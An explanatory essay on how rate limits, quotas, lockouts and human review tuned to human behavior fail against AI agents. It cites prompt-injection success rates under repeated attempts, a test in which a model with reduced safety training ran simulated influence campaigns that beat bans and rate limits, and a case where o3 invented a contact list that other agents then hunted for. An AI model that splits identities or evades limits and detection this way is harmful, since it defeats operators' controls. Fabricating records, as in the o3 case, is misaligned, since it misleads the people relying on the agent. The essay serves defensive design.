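# Safety limits tuned to human behavior, and how they fail when the actor is an AI agent

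## What does it mean to tune a control to human behavior?

In security and risk management, a control is any rule or mechanism that prevents, slows, detects or checks harmful actions. Examples include a daily cap on cash withdrawals, an account lockout after several wrong passwords, and a manager's sign-off on expense claims. Many controls have a threshold, which is the value of a measured quantity at which the control acts, such as 60 requests a minute.

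Many controls work because people type slowly, get tired, hold only a handful of accounts and dislike tedious work. A human-calibrated control is one whose threshold, or lack of one, is based on how people usually behave. Such controls protect websites, payment systems, public consultations and company networks. Their designers seldom had to consider what would happen if the user weren't a person, but AI agents now make that a practical question.

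### How an AI agent differs from a person at a keyboard

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools, websites or programs to reach a goal it was given. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. For example, an agent asked for a cheap flight on Friday might open an airline's site, fill in the form, read an error message about the date format, correct the date and carry on. An agent's principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that is accountable for it.

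Such a system differs from a person at a keyboard in speed, volume, persistence and the ability to run as many copies.

An agent's speed depends heavily on how it connects to a service. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, though one took up to ten to book the flight, so they were not obviously faster than a person. An agent can go far faster if it skips the web pages and sends requests directly to an application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs exchange requests. Speed matters for safety because it raises exposure, the harm an actor can do before a control detects it and someone stops it. If staff need ten minutes to react, an actor making one bad transfer a minute completes ten, while an actor making ten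 a second completes 6,000.

Volume is the total, whatever the pace. A person comparing hotels opens perhaps six listings, while an agent can open all of them. *Beyond Zero*, a 2026 paper on corporate security, puts this in terms of access requests: according to *Beyond Zero* (2026), agents use company resources at a far higher rate than employees do, and older infrastructure strains to authorize tens of millions of simultaneous machine-driven actions a second. (That figure covers machine activity in general, so agents account for only part of it.)

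In *The Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) contrast agents' persistence with the principle of least effort, by which people cut corners on repetitive work. In one of their tests, an agent told to break into a deliberately vulnerable system used two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) trying one approach after another, and made no progress until the researchers gave it more structured instructions. Human testers broke in by identifying the software and looking up its known flaw. The gap in skill is now out of date, but few people would have kept trying for that long. Zhang and colleagues also describe agents as strictly consistent and predictable, which does not fit agents built on language models. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter what these agents do, and that the agents lose track of long tasks.

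Unlike people, AI agents can be copied. An operator who has one working agent can start a hundred more for the price of the computing. This makes identity splitting easy, which means spreading activity over many accounts, addresses or sessions so that each stays under its threshold. People split identities too, but each extra account takes attention to run. Copying also undermines rules that require two people to approve an action, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that giving an action to one agent and its review to another offers a weaker guarantee than using two separate humans.

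### How a designer sets a threshold

Harm is usually hard to measure while it is happening, so the designer picks a proxy, a quantity that the control measures instead. For example, an online shop cannot detect a competitor's intention to copy its whole price list, but it can count requests per minute. The designer then looks at how the proxy varies among ordinary users and sets the limit at a level few honest users exceed.

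Take an invented shop with 100,000 customers. Its logs show that 99.9% of them make fewer than 40 requests a minute, which leaves 100 customers at 40 or more. The designer adds half as much again for headroom and sets the limit at 60:

threshold = headroom factor × 99.9th percentile = 1.5 × 40 = 60

Real guidance works much the same way. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, tells customers to pick a period of normal traffic and look at the request rates, optionally filtering to show only human traffic. Adobe's *Best practices for traffic filter rules including WAF rules* recommends taking the highest rate under normal conditions and setting the limit at a multiple of it. Microsoft prefers the 90th or 95th percentile to the maximum. In its example, the busiest address sent 459 requests in five minutes, the next busiest sent 106, and most stayed well below 30.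 Microsoft then suggests a limit of 120 to 150, which is above every address but one, so the headroom seems to matter more than the percentile.

Any such line produces two kinds of error. False positives are harmless actions that the control stops or flags, and false negatives are harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose that 200 price-copying programs, some fast and some slow, also visit the invented shop, which blocks any visitor that reaches the limit. Each blocked customer costs the shop $30, and each program it misses costs $50.

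| Limit (requests a minute) | Customers blocked (false positives) | Programs missed (false negatives) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,500 | 10 | $45,500 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | $5,000 |
| 60 | 20 | 70 | $4,100 |
| 120 | 2 | 130 | $6,560 |

At a limit of 60, the false positive rate is 20 out of 100,000, or 0.02%, and the false negative rate is 70 out of 200, or 35%. Raising the limit lowers the false positive rate and increases the false negative rate. No limit brings both to zero, because the slowest programs make fewer requests than the most active customers. The best limit also depends on what the errors cost. If a missed program cost $100 instead of $50, the total cost of errors would be $7,000 at a limit of 40 and $7,600 at 60, so the shop would do better with 40.

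Operators can make this trade-off using real data. One of Cloudflare's tools ranks the 50 busiest clients and has a slider that shows how many of them a given limit would have caught. The count doesn't show which clients the limit should catch, so Akamai's *View WAF Rate Control trends* advises operators to investigate the clients over a limit before raising it, since some may be scrapers the site approves of or its own monitoring system. The designer also needs a fallback rule that determines whether a control allows the action, refuses it or asks a person when it cannot complete its check.

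The number 60 thus records how fast people shop. It has very little to do with how much copying the shop can stand.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The shop's limit is an explicit threshold, like the cash machine's daily cap. Somebody chose the number, it is recorded in a settings file or a contract, and somebody can change it.

Other bounds were never written down and exist only because people have limited speed, effort or patience. These are implicit limits. A town council that invites comments on a building plan sets no maximum number of letters, because a letter takes an evening to write and most residents would rather do something else. The consultation is an effort gate, a process that limits demand because participating takes time and work. Similarly, an employee may have permission to open 200,000 company documents but open only thirty a week. *Beyond Zero* warns of agents that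 receive the full, often excessive, permissions of their human user. Such an agent can open all 200,000 documents and lacks the habits that kept the employee's access harmless.

Implicit limits are harder to find than explicit ones because there is no setting to look up. *AI Security Priorities* comes close to describing this problem when it observes that designers of identity and access systems had in mind people with stable roles and fairly predictable patterns of access. Because those people were already fairly predictable, nobody needed to build a control to enforce it.

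Human judgment can also be the control itself. A pharmacist reads a prescription before filling it and stops if the dose looks wrong. The pharmacist is there to notice problems that no threshold captures. But reviewers have a limited review capacity, which is the number of items they can check properly in a given time. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each prescription can check thirty an hour.

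In practice, the three kinds of control depend on each other. A company may require a receipt for expenses above $50, which is an explicit threshold. A manager then reads the claims and judges whether they are reasonable. The manager can read them properly because no employee bothers to file 300 small claims a month, which is an implicit limit not written in the expense policy.

### What agents add to the old problem of bots

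Bots, programs that automate activity on the web, defeated some of these controls long before AI agents existed. Wang and colleagues write that bots usually evade controls by changing their network addresses and browser characteristics, keeping request rates low, and imitating human behavior. Site operators could still manage by admitting a few useful bots by name, especially search engines, and treating most other automation as a nuisance or an attack.

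Agents make that division harder to keep, partly because they adapt. An ordinary script tends to fail when a page changes or an unexpected question appears, whereas the loop that Reid and colleagues describe lets an agent try another strategy. According to Wang and colleagues, agents also typically operate real browsers with generic identifiers, and some run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from a home network. By contrast, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. The measurements are by DataDome, a company that sells bot protection. The type of address alone therefore doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent.

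The larger change is that many agents act for honest users. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that browses products quickly and checks out, which may be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud operation, since both behave the same way. Sites lost little by blocking all automation when most of it was unwelcome, but now each block may turn away a customer. *RADAR* (2026) considers the dilemma even harder for government sites, because public portals are valuable targets and citizens and businesses may come to depend on agents to use them. Several of the changes that would help those agents would also help malicious ones.

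### How much traffic comes from agents

More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The post describes this as "agent traffic" crossing a historic threshold, but non-human traffic includes every search-engine crawler, price scraper and monitoring script, so AI agents account for less of it than the headlines suggest.

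Even the share of traffic that comes from all bots depends on what is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), using Cloudflare's public data, puts bots at 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's count for HTML pages alone was 57.5% in June. The security company Imperva, which includes API calls, found that bots made up more than 53% of traffic across its customers in 2025. None of these figures separates AI agents from other bots, on the web or in API traffic.

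AI traffic is a smaller part of the total, and most of it does not come from agents either. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to build models. Other systems fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question, which *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) distinguishes from periodic crawling. Neither fills in forms or buys anything. In Cloudflare's third-quarter data, as reported by TechnologyChecker, training made up 47.62% of AI crawling, mixed purposes 38.86%, search 8.26% and fetches in response to a user's action 3.66%. These categories are somewhat uncertain, since Cloudflare recently reclassified its historical data and moved about eight percentage points of August's crawling from search to training.

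The best counts of AI agents alone come from companies that sell bot protection and see only their own customers' traffic. HUMAN Security put agents and agentic browsers at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers. Traffic from agents and agentic browsers had grown 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers produced about half of them. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. If a third of the quarter's requests came in September, agentic browsers made about 0.7% of that month's total.

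*AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) uses data from the company 51Degrees on bots that harvest content. Applying the 0.7% and 1.7% to that 13% suggests that agents make one or two of every thousand web requests. This estimate mixes three companies' definitions, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at most. It is probably low, too, because an agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Website counts also miss most of the work that agents do on a user's own files. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

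Even a small share of requests can matter to these controls if those requests reach sensitive pages. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and 81% of those visits were to forms. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) found that agent traffic grew 27% in August. About 80% of it went to product and search pages, 7.1% to account pages and 2.1% to checkout and payment. Sites blocked 21.9% of agent traffic that month, the highest rate HUMAN Security had recorded, though the company does not say how many of the blocked agents were working for honest customers.

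## How can a limit that works on people fail on agents?

A limit calibrated to human behavior can fail on AI agents in at least six ways. In the simplest, no one has bad intent, but an honest agent can still exceed a limit that honest people stay under.

### Honest agents cross the line

The invented shop blocks any visitor that reaches 60 requests a minute. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find the cheapest ink for an old printer. The agent opens 90 product pages in a minute, the shop blocks it, and the customer buys the ink elsewhere. The shop's software counted the requests correctly, but a high request rate was a usable sign of copying only while few honest visitors were that fast.

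If 2% of the shop's 100,000 customers send agents and half of those agents reach the limit of 60, the shop blocks another 1,000 customers. At $30 each, that raises the cost of errors from $4,100 to $34,100. Doubling the limit to 120 would avoid blocking agents that stay below it, but it would also let 60 more copying programs through.

A site can't identify this kind of error from its block count. *RADAR* points out that when a government site blocks an agent on a transaction page, the bot control may be working as intended. To tell whether a block was an error, the operator would have to know who sent the agent and why.

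### Many identities under one limit

A ticket seller allows four tickets per account. Someone with 500 accounts buys 2,000 tickets, and every account looks like a fan with three friends. In general, an actor with N identities, each under a limit of L actions, can take

total actions = N × L

Reid and colleagues use the security term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many. They cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Many of those agents may have been harmless, but a limit per agent would have given the average person about 88 times the intended allowance.

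The formula assumes that the actor uses every identity fully and that the operator can't link them. If the operator can link them, N is smaller. For example, if the 500 accounts share 20 payment cards and the seller applies the limit by card, the buyer gets 80 tickets, or four per card. Bans are less effective against an actor who replaces banned accounts, because N then includes every account opened during the campaign. Splitting actions across identities is profitable whenever L actions earn more than another identity costs. At a profit of $30 a ticket, an account is worth $120 to a reseller, so a check that costs $1 to pass won't deter them.

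### Implicit limits disappear

An employee with permission to open 200,000 documents would need 208 eight-hour days to copy them all at one every 30 seconds, so a company that reviews its access logs once a month would notice long before the employee finished. An agent with the same permission, opening 20 documents a second, would finish in under three hours and could copy them all between two monthly reviews. Reid and colleagues add that deterrents such as dismissal don't apply to agents, so agents also lack one of the employee's reasons for restraint.

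Schwartau, a security writer, expresses the underlying idea as an inequality. A defense holds if the protection time P, which is how long it holds an attacker up, exceeds the detection time D plus the response time R:

P > D + R

In Schwartau's example, a jewelry store's alarm takes one second to detect a break-in and the police take another 120 to respond, so the store needs a window that resists for more than 121 seconds. The company with 200,000 documents had a protection time (P) of many months, but only because people open files slowly.

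When each action does harm by itself, the quantity to watch is exposure:

exposure = action rate × (detection time + response time) × harm per action

Say a company needs 10 minutes to notice a run of false refunds and 5 more to stop it. In that time, a person issuing 2 a minute makes 30 refunds, while an agent issuing 20 a second makes 18,000. At $5 a refund, the loss rises from $150 to $90,000. To keep it at $150, the company would have to detect and stop the agent within 1.5 seconds. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure such as power and water, includes the delay from detection to containment among its five criteria for judging whether an AI system is safe to deploy.

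The exposure formula treats detection time as fixed, which is often wrong. If the alarm sounds after 100 refunds, the agent sets it off in five seconds and the person in 50 minutes. The agent then issues another 6,000 refunds during the response, for a total of 6,100, about a third of the first estimate. The formula also assumes that every action does equal harm and that nothing downstream slows the agent. A payment system that handles only two refunds a second would cap the total at 1,800.

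Patience is another implicit limit. Imagine an online form that wrongly approves one false claim in 1,000. A person gives up after perhaps 20 tries, while an agent can make 5,000. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 2% in 20 tries and 99.3% in 5,000. A designer who accepted that error rate was also relying on people to stop at 20 tries.

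### Where the repeated-tries formula misleads

The formula works for a single target with a fixed p, but it can be far off when p is an average across targets. Suppose 100 companies use such forms. Ten of the forms approve one false claim in 100 and the other ninety never approve any, so the average p is still 0.001. With 20 tries at each form, an attacker gets through about 1.8% of them, close to the formula's 2%. With 5,000 tries at each, the attacker gets through only the ten weak forms, or 10%, while the formula gives 99.3%.

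*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in data on repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of success rose with more tries as fast as the formula predicts. The average across all prompts rose much more slowly, because a small fraction of them had very low odds of success on any one try.

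Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, show how wide the gap can get. In the table below, the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for the older Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In the formula column, p is the measured success rate per try.

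| Model under attack | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5 | 10 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, coding tasks | 200 | 100% | 77.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding tasks, with injection detectors | 200 | 98% | 45% |

In the 200-try test, 9.26% of all tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The successes were spread unevenly, and nine of the 40 scenarios had none. The attacker was a program that had trained on the same scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually lack that advantage and can't make so many tries, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

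Detection changes the arithmetic a great deal. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives every attempt its own probability of detection. Suppose that each false claim has a 1% chance, d, of getting the claimant banned. The chance of a success before the ban is then roughly

p / (p + d) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

however many tries the agent had planned. That figure is for one identity. An actor with 50 accounts gets 50 such chances, and 1 − 0.91^50 is about 99%, so identity splitting cancels almost everything that detection achieved.

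Tries can also build on each other. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* considers defenses that stay broken once someone has beaten them, as when a stolen password goes on working. If an attacker must pass two such checks in a row, and each stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the attacker needs about 2,000 tries, though a designer might expect it to take a million.

Attempts that repeat an old idea, however, add little to the chance of success. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) models attempts that reuse earlier versions, so new versions become rarer over time. If the chance of a new version at the nth attempt is 1/√n, then 5,000 attempts contain about 140 new versions, and the chance of at least one success drops from 99.3% to 13%. How far this applies to an agent depends on whether it varies its approach. If it also learns from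 its failures, its chance of success on each new attempt rises.

### Checks that can't finish and reviewers who can't keep up

Many checks cover only the inputs that their designers expected. For example, a company might scan outgoing files for customer data but let files over 100 megabytes through unscanned, because its staff almost never send files that large. Out of 100,000 files a month, ten go unscanned. Then the staff start using agents that bundle a whole project into one archive. If 5% of files now exceed the limit, 5,000 go unscanned each month. This can happen without an attacker, though an attacker who learns of the limit can exploit it.

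Changing the fallback rule mostly replaces one problem with another. Refusing large files would stop honest agents, and sending those files to a person would create 5,000 reviews a month. The company can at least measure how strong the fallback is. Anthropic did this for a related arrangement, in which a classifier passes risky requests to an older model. In one set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs when the older model answered and in four of 5,471 when the newer one did. Those counts are too small to reveal a modest difference, but a large weakness in the older model would have shown up.

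A control can also flag the right things and still fail because reviewers can't keep up. Suppose software flags 1% of payments for a manager to check. The manager has ten to read each day when staff make 1,000 payments, but 500 when agents make 50,000, even though the software is as accurate as before. Reid and colleagues describe how overloaded reviewers come to over-trust automated output and approve by reflex, often long before anything visibly goes wrong. Flags pile up whenever they arrive faster than people can check them, and the same can happen to fraud alerts when agents make purchases.

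### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose a thousand companies use copies of one model to pay their bills, and the model misreads one invoice layout in 1,000. A large supplier to all of them changes its layout. If the copies made mistakes independently, about one company would send a wrong payment after each change. If all the copies make the same mistakes, 999 changes out of 1,000 cause no wrong payments, and the other causes 1,000 in a morning. The average is one wrong payment per change in both cases, so a control tuned to the average gives no warning of the second. Reid and colleagues observe that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent to this shared failure. Thapa and colleagues use the term "common-mode exposure" for weaknesses that reach many organizations through a shared supplier or model.

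Copies of an agent differ somewhat, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, ran a model called Opus eight times on each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Opus fully passed six tasks every time and eight tasks never, so all eight runs had the same result on 14 tasks. If each run were a coin toss, that would happen on fewer than one task in 100. Results varied on the other 11 tasks, so a second run there would have given the operator more information.

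Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models. According to Reid and colleagues, it found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared errors more often, so better models may make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

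*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. By this formula, three models at 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1. The models in that study are old by now, and forecasting differs from checking payments, but rules that require two approvals depend on independence in the same way. If each checker misses one bad payment in 20, two independent checkers together miss one in 400. Two checkers with identical blind spots still miss one in 20.

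Different models can also pass an error to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list while people kept telling them it did not exist.

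### Is this only the old bot problem?

Good evidence supports the skeptical view that agents only add to the bots sites already deal with, and that better bot detection will take care of them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two measurements of mouse activity were enough to identify every agent tested, at every level of evasion. The signal came from the software operating the browser, not the AI model, so an ordinary bot using the same software would presumably have been detected too.

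Detection of this kind shows that a visitor is a machine, but not whether it is working for an honest customer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a design proposal, argues that blanket blocking is not a legitimate long-term policy because agents act as proxies for people. A site with hardly any agent customers may reasonably go on blocking agents, but it will turn away more customers as more of them send agents.

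A limit can also fail because an agent adapts to it. Anthropic tested this ability by having its model run influence campaigns over several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms that banned accounts and imposed rate limits. A version with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 24 and 23.5 for the previous model. The fully trained version refused to take part. The scores suggest that bans and rate limits were not much of an obstacle, but they are poor evidence of persuasive power because the audience was simulated.

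| Failure | With ordinary bots | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users cross the line | Uncommon, and sites could approve search engines by name | Many honest agents, acting for many different principals |
| Identity splitting | Routine | Each identity can behave differently and recover from a ban |
| An implicit limit disappears | Speed and repetition | Also work that used to take thought, such as writing a letter |
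| A check can't finish | Attackers supplied awkward inputs | Honest agents supply them by accident |
| Reviewers get too much | Largely junk that a filter could discard | Plausible items that someone has to read |
| Copies make the same mistake | Shared software faults, including in trading programs | Shared errors of judgment |

The skeptic is mostly right about identity splitting and high-speed guessing. Agents make these old attacks easier to carry out and more persistent, but better bot detection still helps against both. It doesn't help the customer who wanted printer ink, because a perfect bot detector would block that customer's agent every time.

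## What happens to rate limits, quotas and size caps?

A shop that allows 60 requests a minute has to decide how to count them. The choice hardly mattered while nearly every customer stayed well below 60, but an agent that sends requests in bursts can get twice as many through one kind of counter as through another.

### Three ways to count requests

A rate limit caps the requests that one client can make in a short period, and a quota does the same for a longer one, such as a month. The operator decides what counts as a client, such as an account, a network address or an API key (a code that identifies a customer's software). When a client exceeds its limit, the service usually returns error 429, "Too Many Requests", often with the number of seconds to wait. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes three common ways of counting requests.

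A fixed window resets the request count to zero at the start of each clock minute. Once the service has accepted sixty requests, it refuses any more until the next minute begins.

A sliding window has no fixed start time. When a request arrives, the service deletes its records of requests more than 60 seconds old and counts the rest. If fewer than 60 remain, it accepts the new request and records its time.

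A token bucket limits how often a client can make requests. Each client has a bucket that holds up to 60 tokens and gains one every second. (These tokens are unrelated to the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

Suppose an agent that has been idle for a while sends 120 requests, five a second, from 12:00:48 to 12:01:12.

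| Time | Sent | Fixed window accepts | Sliding window accepts | Token bucket accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:48 to 12:01:00 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 12:01:00 to 12:01:12 | 60 | 60 | 0 | about 24 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 60 | about 84 |

The fixed window allows twice the limit in 24 seconds because its count resets halfway through the burst. The sliding window still counts the first 60 requests, so it refuses the rest. The bucket starts with 60 tokens and gains 24 more during the burst.

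Sliding windows are the most exact of the three, but they need more memory because they store the time of every request. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan estimates 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for either of the other methods.

The agent that opened 90 pages to find printer ink would do best with the token bucket, which would accept all 90 requests if the agent spread them evenly over a minute. With a fixed window, the result would depend on when the agent started. If it started on the minute, the limiter would reject the last 30 requests, but if it started 30 seconds later, 45 requests would fall in each minute and all 90 would get through.

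Guan's own design also refuses any request that arrives too soon after the previous one. If the minimum gap were half a second, a person clicking links would seldom notice it, but an agent that sent ten requests at once would have nine refused, even if it sent no others all day.

Over several hours, the three methods give nearly the same result. An agent that keeps to 60 requests a minute can make 3,600 an hour under any of them, so it could copy a list of 50,000 prices in about 14 hours. The limit restricts only how fast requests are made, and the shop was relying on people getting bored to keep the total down.

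### A cap with a stated reason

Operators often base limits on typical use, as GitLab (2025), which hosts software projects, did for several of its APIs. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a different kind of reason for the limit in SP 800-63B, its login guidelines. A service that follows them must disable a login method, such as a password or code generator, after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account.

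The cap has no time window. A program that makes 100 guesses in a second gets no further than a person who takes a month. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account, and gives the example of a six-digit code. There are a million such codes, so

chance of a correct guess = 100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

Because this cap starts from an acceptable risk, it works equally well against a person and an agent guessing the code to one account. (An attacker guessing a password that somebody made up will do better than 1 in 10,000, since people choose common ones.)

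Even so, the cap leaves two gaps. The first is that it applies to each account separately. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts will get into one on average, and has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The second is that NIST recommends erasing earlier failures after a successful login, so that an honest user's typing errors don't add up. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins. Few people would keep that up for a year, but a program could, and its roughly 36,000 guesses would have a 3.5% chance of success.

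NIST's rules for biometrics combine a cap with a delay. A fingerprint reader that doesn't check for fake fingers must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt after the fifth failure, and shut off after 50 failures. The shutoff stops both people and programs. The waits add up to about 23 minutes, which might put off a person but would make no difference to a program.

### One instruction, many requests

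Counting requests makes sense if each one represents roughly the same amount of work. For a person clicking links, that is close enough. With agents, one instruction can start a tree of requests. tianpan.co's *Rate Limit Hierarchy Collapse* gives an illustration in which a user asks one question and the agent makes eleven calls in parallel. Some of those start further agents that make calls of their own, until 47 workers are drawing on the same allowance. If every call starts another agent that makes b calls, and this continues for d levels, then

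total calls = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

If each call triggers five more, a single instruction produces 31 calls after two levels and 156 after three. A user limited to 60 calls a minute could therefore run out after giving two short instructions.

An agent that uses up a rate limit often blocks other people. If a company's hundred employees share an API key, one employee's agent can use up the minute's allowance, and the service will refuse requests from the other 99. The company's administrators may not notice, because average use over the hour can stay well under the limit.

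*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers started 11 programming agents at once through the same API key and network proxy, and three failed, each after using about 45,000 language-model tokens. The errors were dropped connections and a gateway failure, so the cause was congestion, not a rate limit. The service had enough capacity to run all 11 in sequence, and the researchers believe that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

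The researchers then tested agents on a simulated service. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, a group of five agents all finished, but a group of ten all failed. Across the scenarios with ten or more uncoordinated agents, between 72% and 100% failed. Most real software would probably fail less often, because each simulated agent gave up at its first unrecoverable error. The researchers' scheduler, which spaces out requests and retries those that fail, cut failures to between 0% and 18%. Its automatic retries helped most. Limiting the number of simultaneous requests did little by itself, and 82% of agents still failed.

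### Retries add load

Retries rescue the individual agent by sending more traffic to a service that is already refusing some. The software that runs agents in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a test of financial research, tries again up to eight times after a rate-limit error, so one request can become nine. If the service refuses a fraction f of all attempts at random, the average number of attempts per request is

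(1 − f^9) / (1 − f)

Each request takes an average of 1.1 attempts when the service refuses 10% of attempts, 2 when it refuses half and 6.1 when it refuses 90%. Retries therefore add the most load when the service can least handle it. In Guan's algorithms, a refused request doesn't use up any of the client's allowance, but the server still has to receive and answer it.

Most software uses exponential backoff, waiting longer after each refusal and typically doubling the delay. This works less well when many requests fail together. If an agent makes eleven parallel calls and all are refused, it may retry all eleven at the same moment unless its software adds enough randomness to the delays.

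*Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) tested backoff in emulations where independent clients shared a quota, and found that it produced many 429 errors. Two alternatives that also took congestion into account reduced errors by 70% to 97%, but took 12% to 28% longer to complete all the requests. That looks worthwhile for a company running its own agents. A public website can't control how its visitors' software retries, so it has to plan for the retries it receives.

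Language models add a second layer of retries. A person who sees "Too Many Requests" will usually wait. According to tianpan.co, a model may treat the error as a sign that the tool is broken and try another way of doing the same thing, while the software underneath also retries. If the model tries three approaches and the software makes nine attempts at each, the service receives 27 requests. A person pressing the reload button would probably have sent two or three.

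### Requests of very different sizes

GitHub had to stop charging by the request for Copilot, its AI programming tool. Under the old plans, GitHub (2026) explained, a quick question and an autonomous programming session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. Since June 1, 2026, it has charged by the language-model token instead. Agents had also disrupted GitHub's capacity plans for the rest of its service. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025 and decided by February 2026 that it needed to prepare for thirty times its scale.

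The new plans also ended the fallback to a cheaper model for users who ran out of requests. A person might have taken the switch as a cue to stop for the day, but an agent could have kept working through the night. Now work stops when the credits run out, unless the customer has agreed to pay for more.

A token bucket can make the same kind of adjustment by taking several tokens for an action that uses more resources. But the operator has to know how many to take before the action starts, which is difficult with language models because nobody knows how long an answer will be. A cautious operator can reserve enough tokens for the longest answer allowed and return what the agent doesn't use, but the service will then sometimes refuse work that would have fit within the limit.

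*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and tests software that estimates the cost of each call before sending it. An early version underestimated calls that included tool descriptions, so it reserved too little. Another version measured the entire message and refused the over-budget call before spending anything. On some test tasks, the software saved nothing because the model finished below the cap without it.

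The amount of computing a request uses is still a poor measure of the harm it can do. Writing a long report takes far more computing than changing a supplier's bank details in a company's payment system, but the change could lose the company a great deal of money. Only a limit weighted by harm would count the change of bank details as the larger request.

### Agents can get the blame for someone else's requests

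GitLab introduced new limits for its free plan in October 2026, and the software developer Cockayne soon began to hit them (*I blamed the agents for my rate limit*, 2026). Cockayne at first suspected the twenty or so agent sessions working on Cockayne's projects. All of them had until recently used Cockayne's own credentials, so GitLab counted their requests together with Cockayne's. Cockayne had started giving each type of agent a separate account when the warnings appeared again one morning, after the agents had been idle all night.

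One of the agents then traced the problem by reading GitLab's request counter every ten seconds. The count jumped from 9 to 78 in one interval. Eight minutes later it jumped from 94 to 130, and GitLab refused further requests, citing a limit of 100 a minute. Both jumps came while Cockayne was opening proposed code changes in a browser. Each page loaded its comments, test results and other parts separately, for an estimated 25 to 35 requests, so opening three or four pages in quick succession could use up the limit. The monitoring was using about 6% of it.

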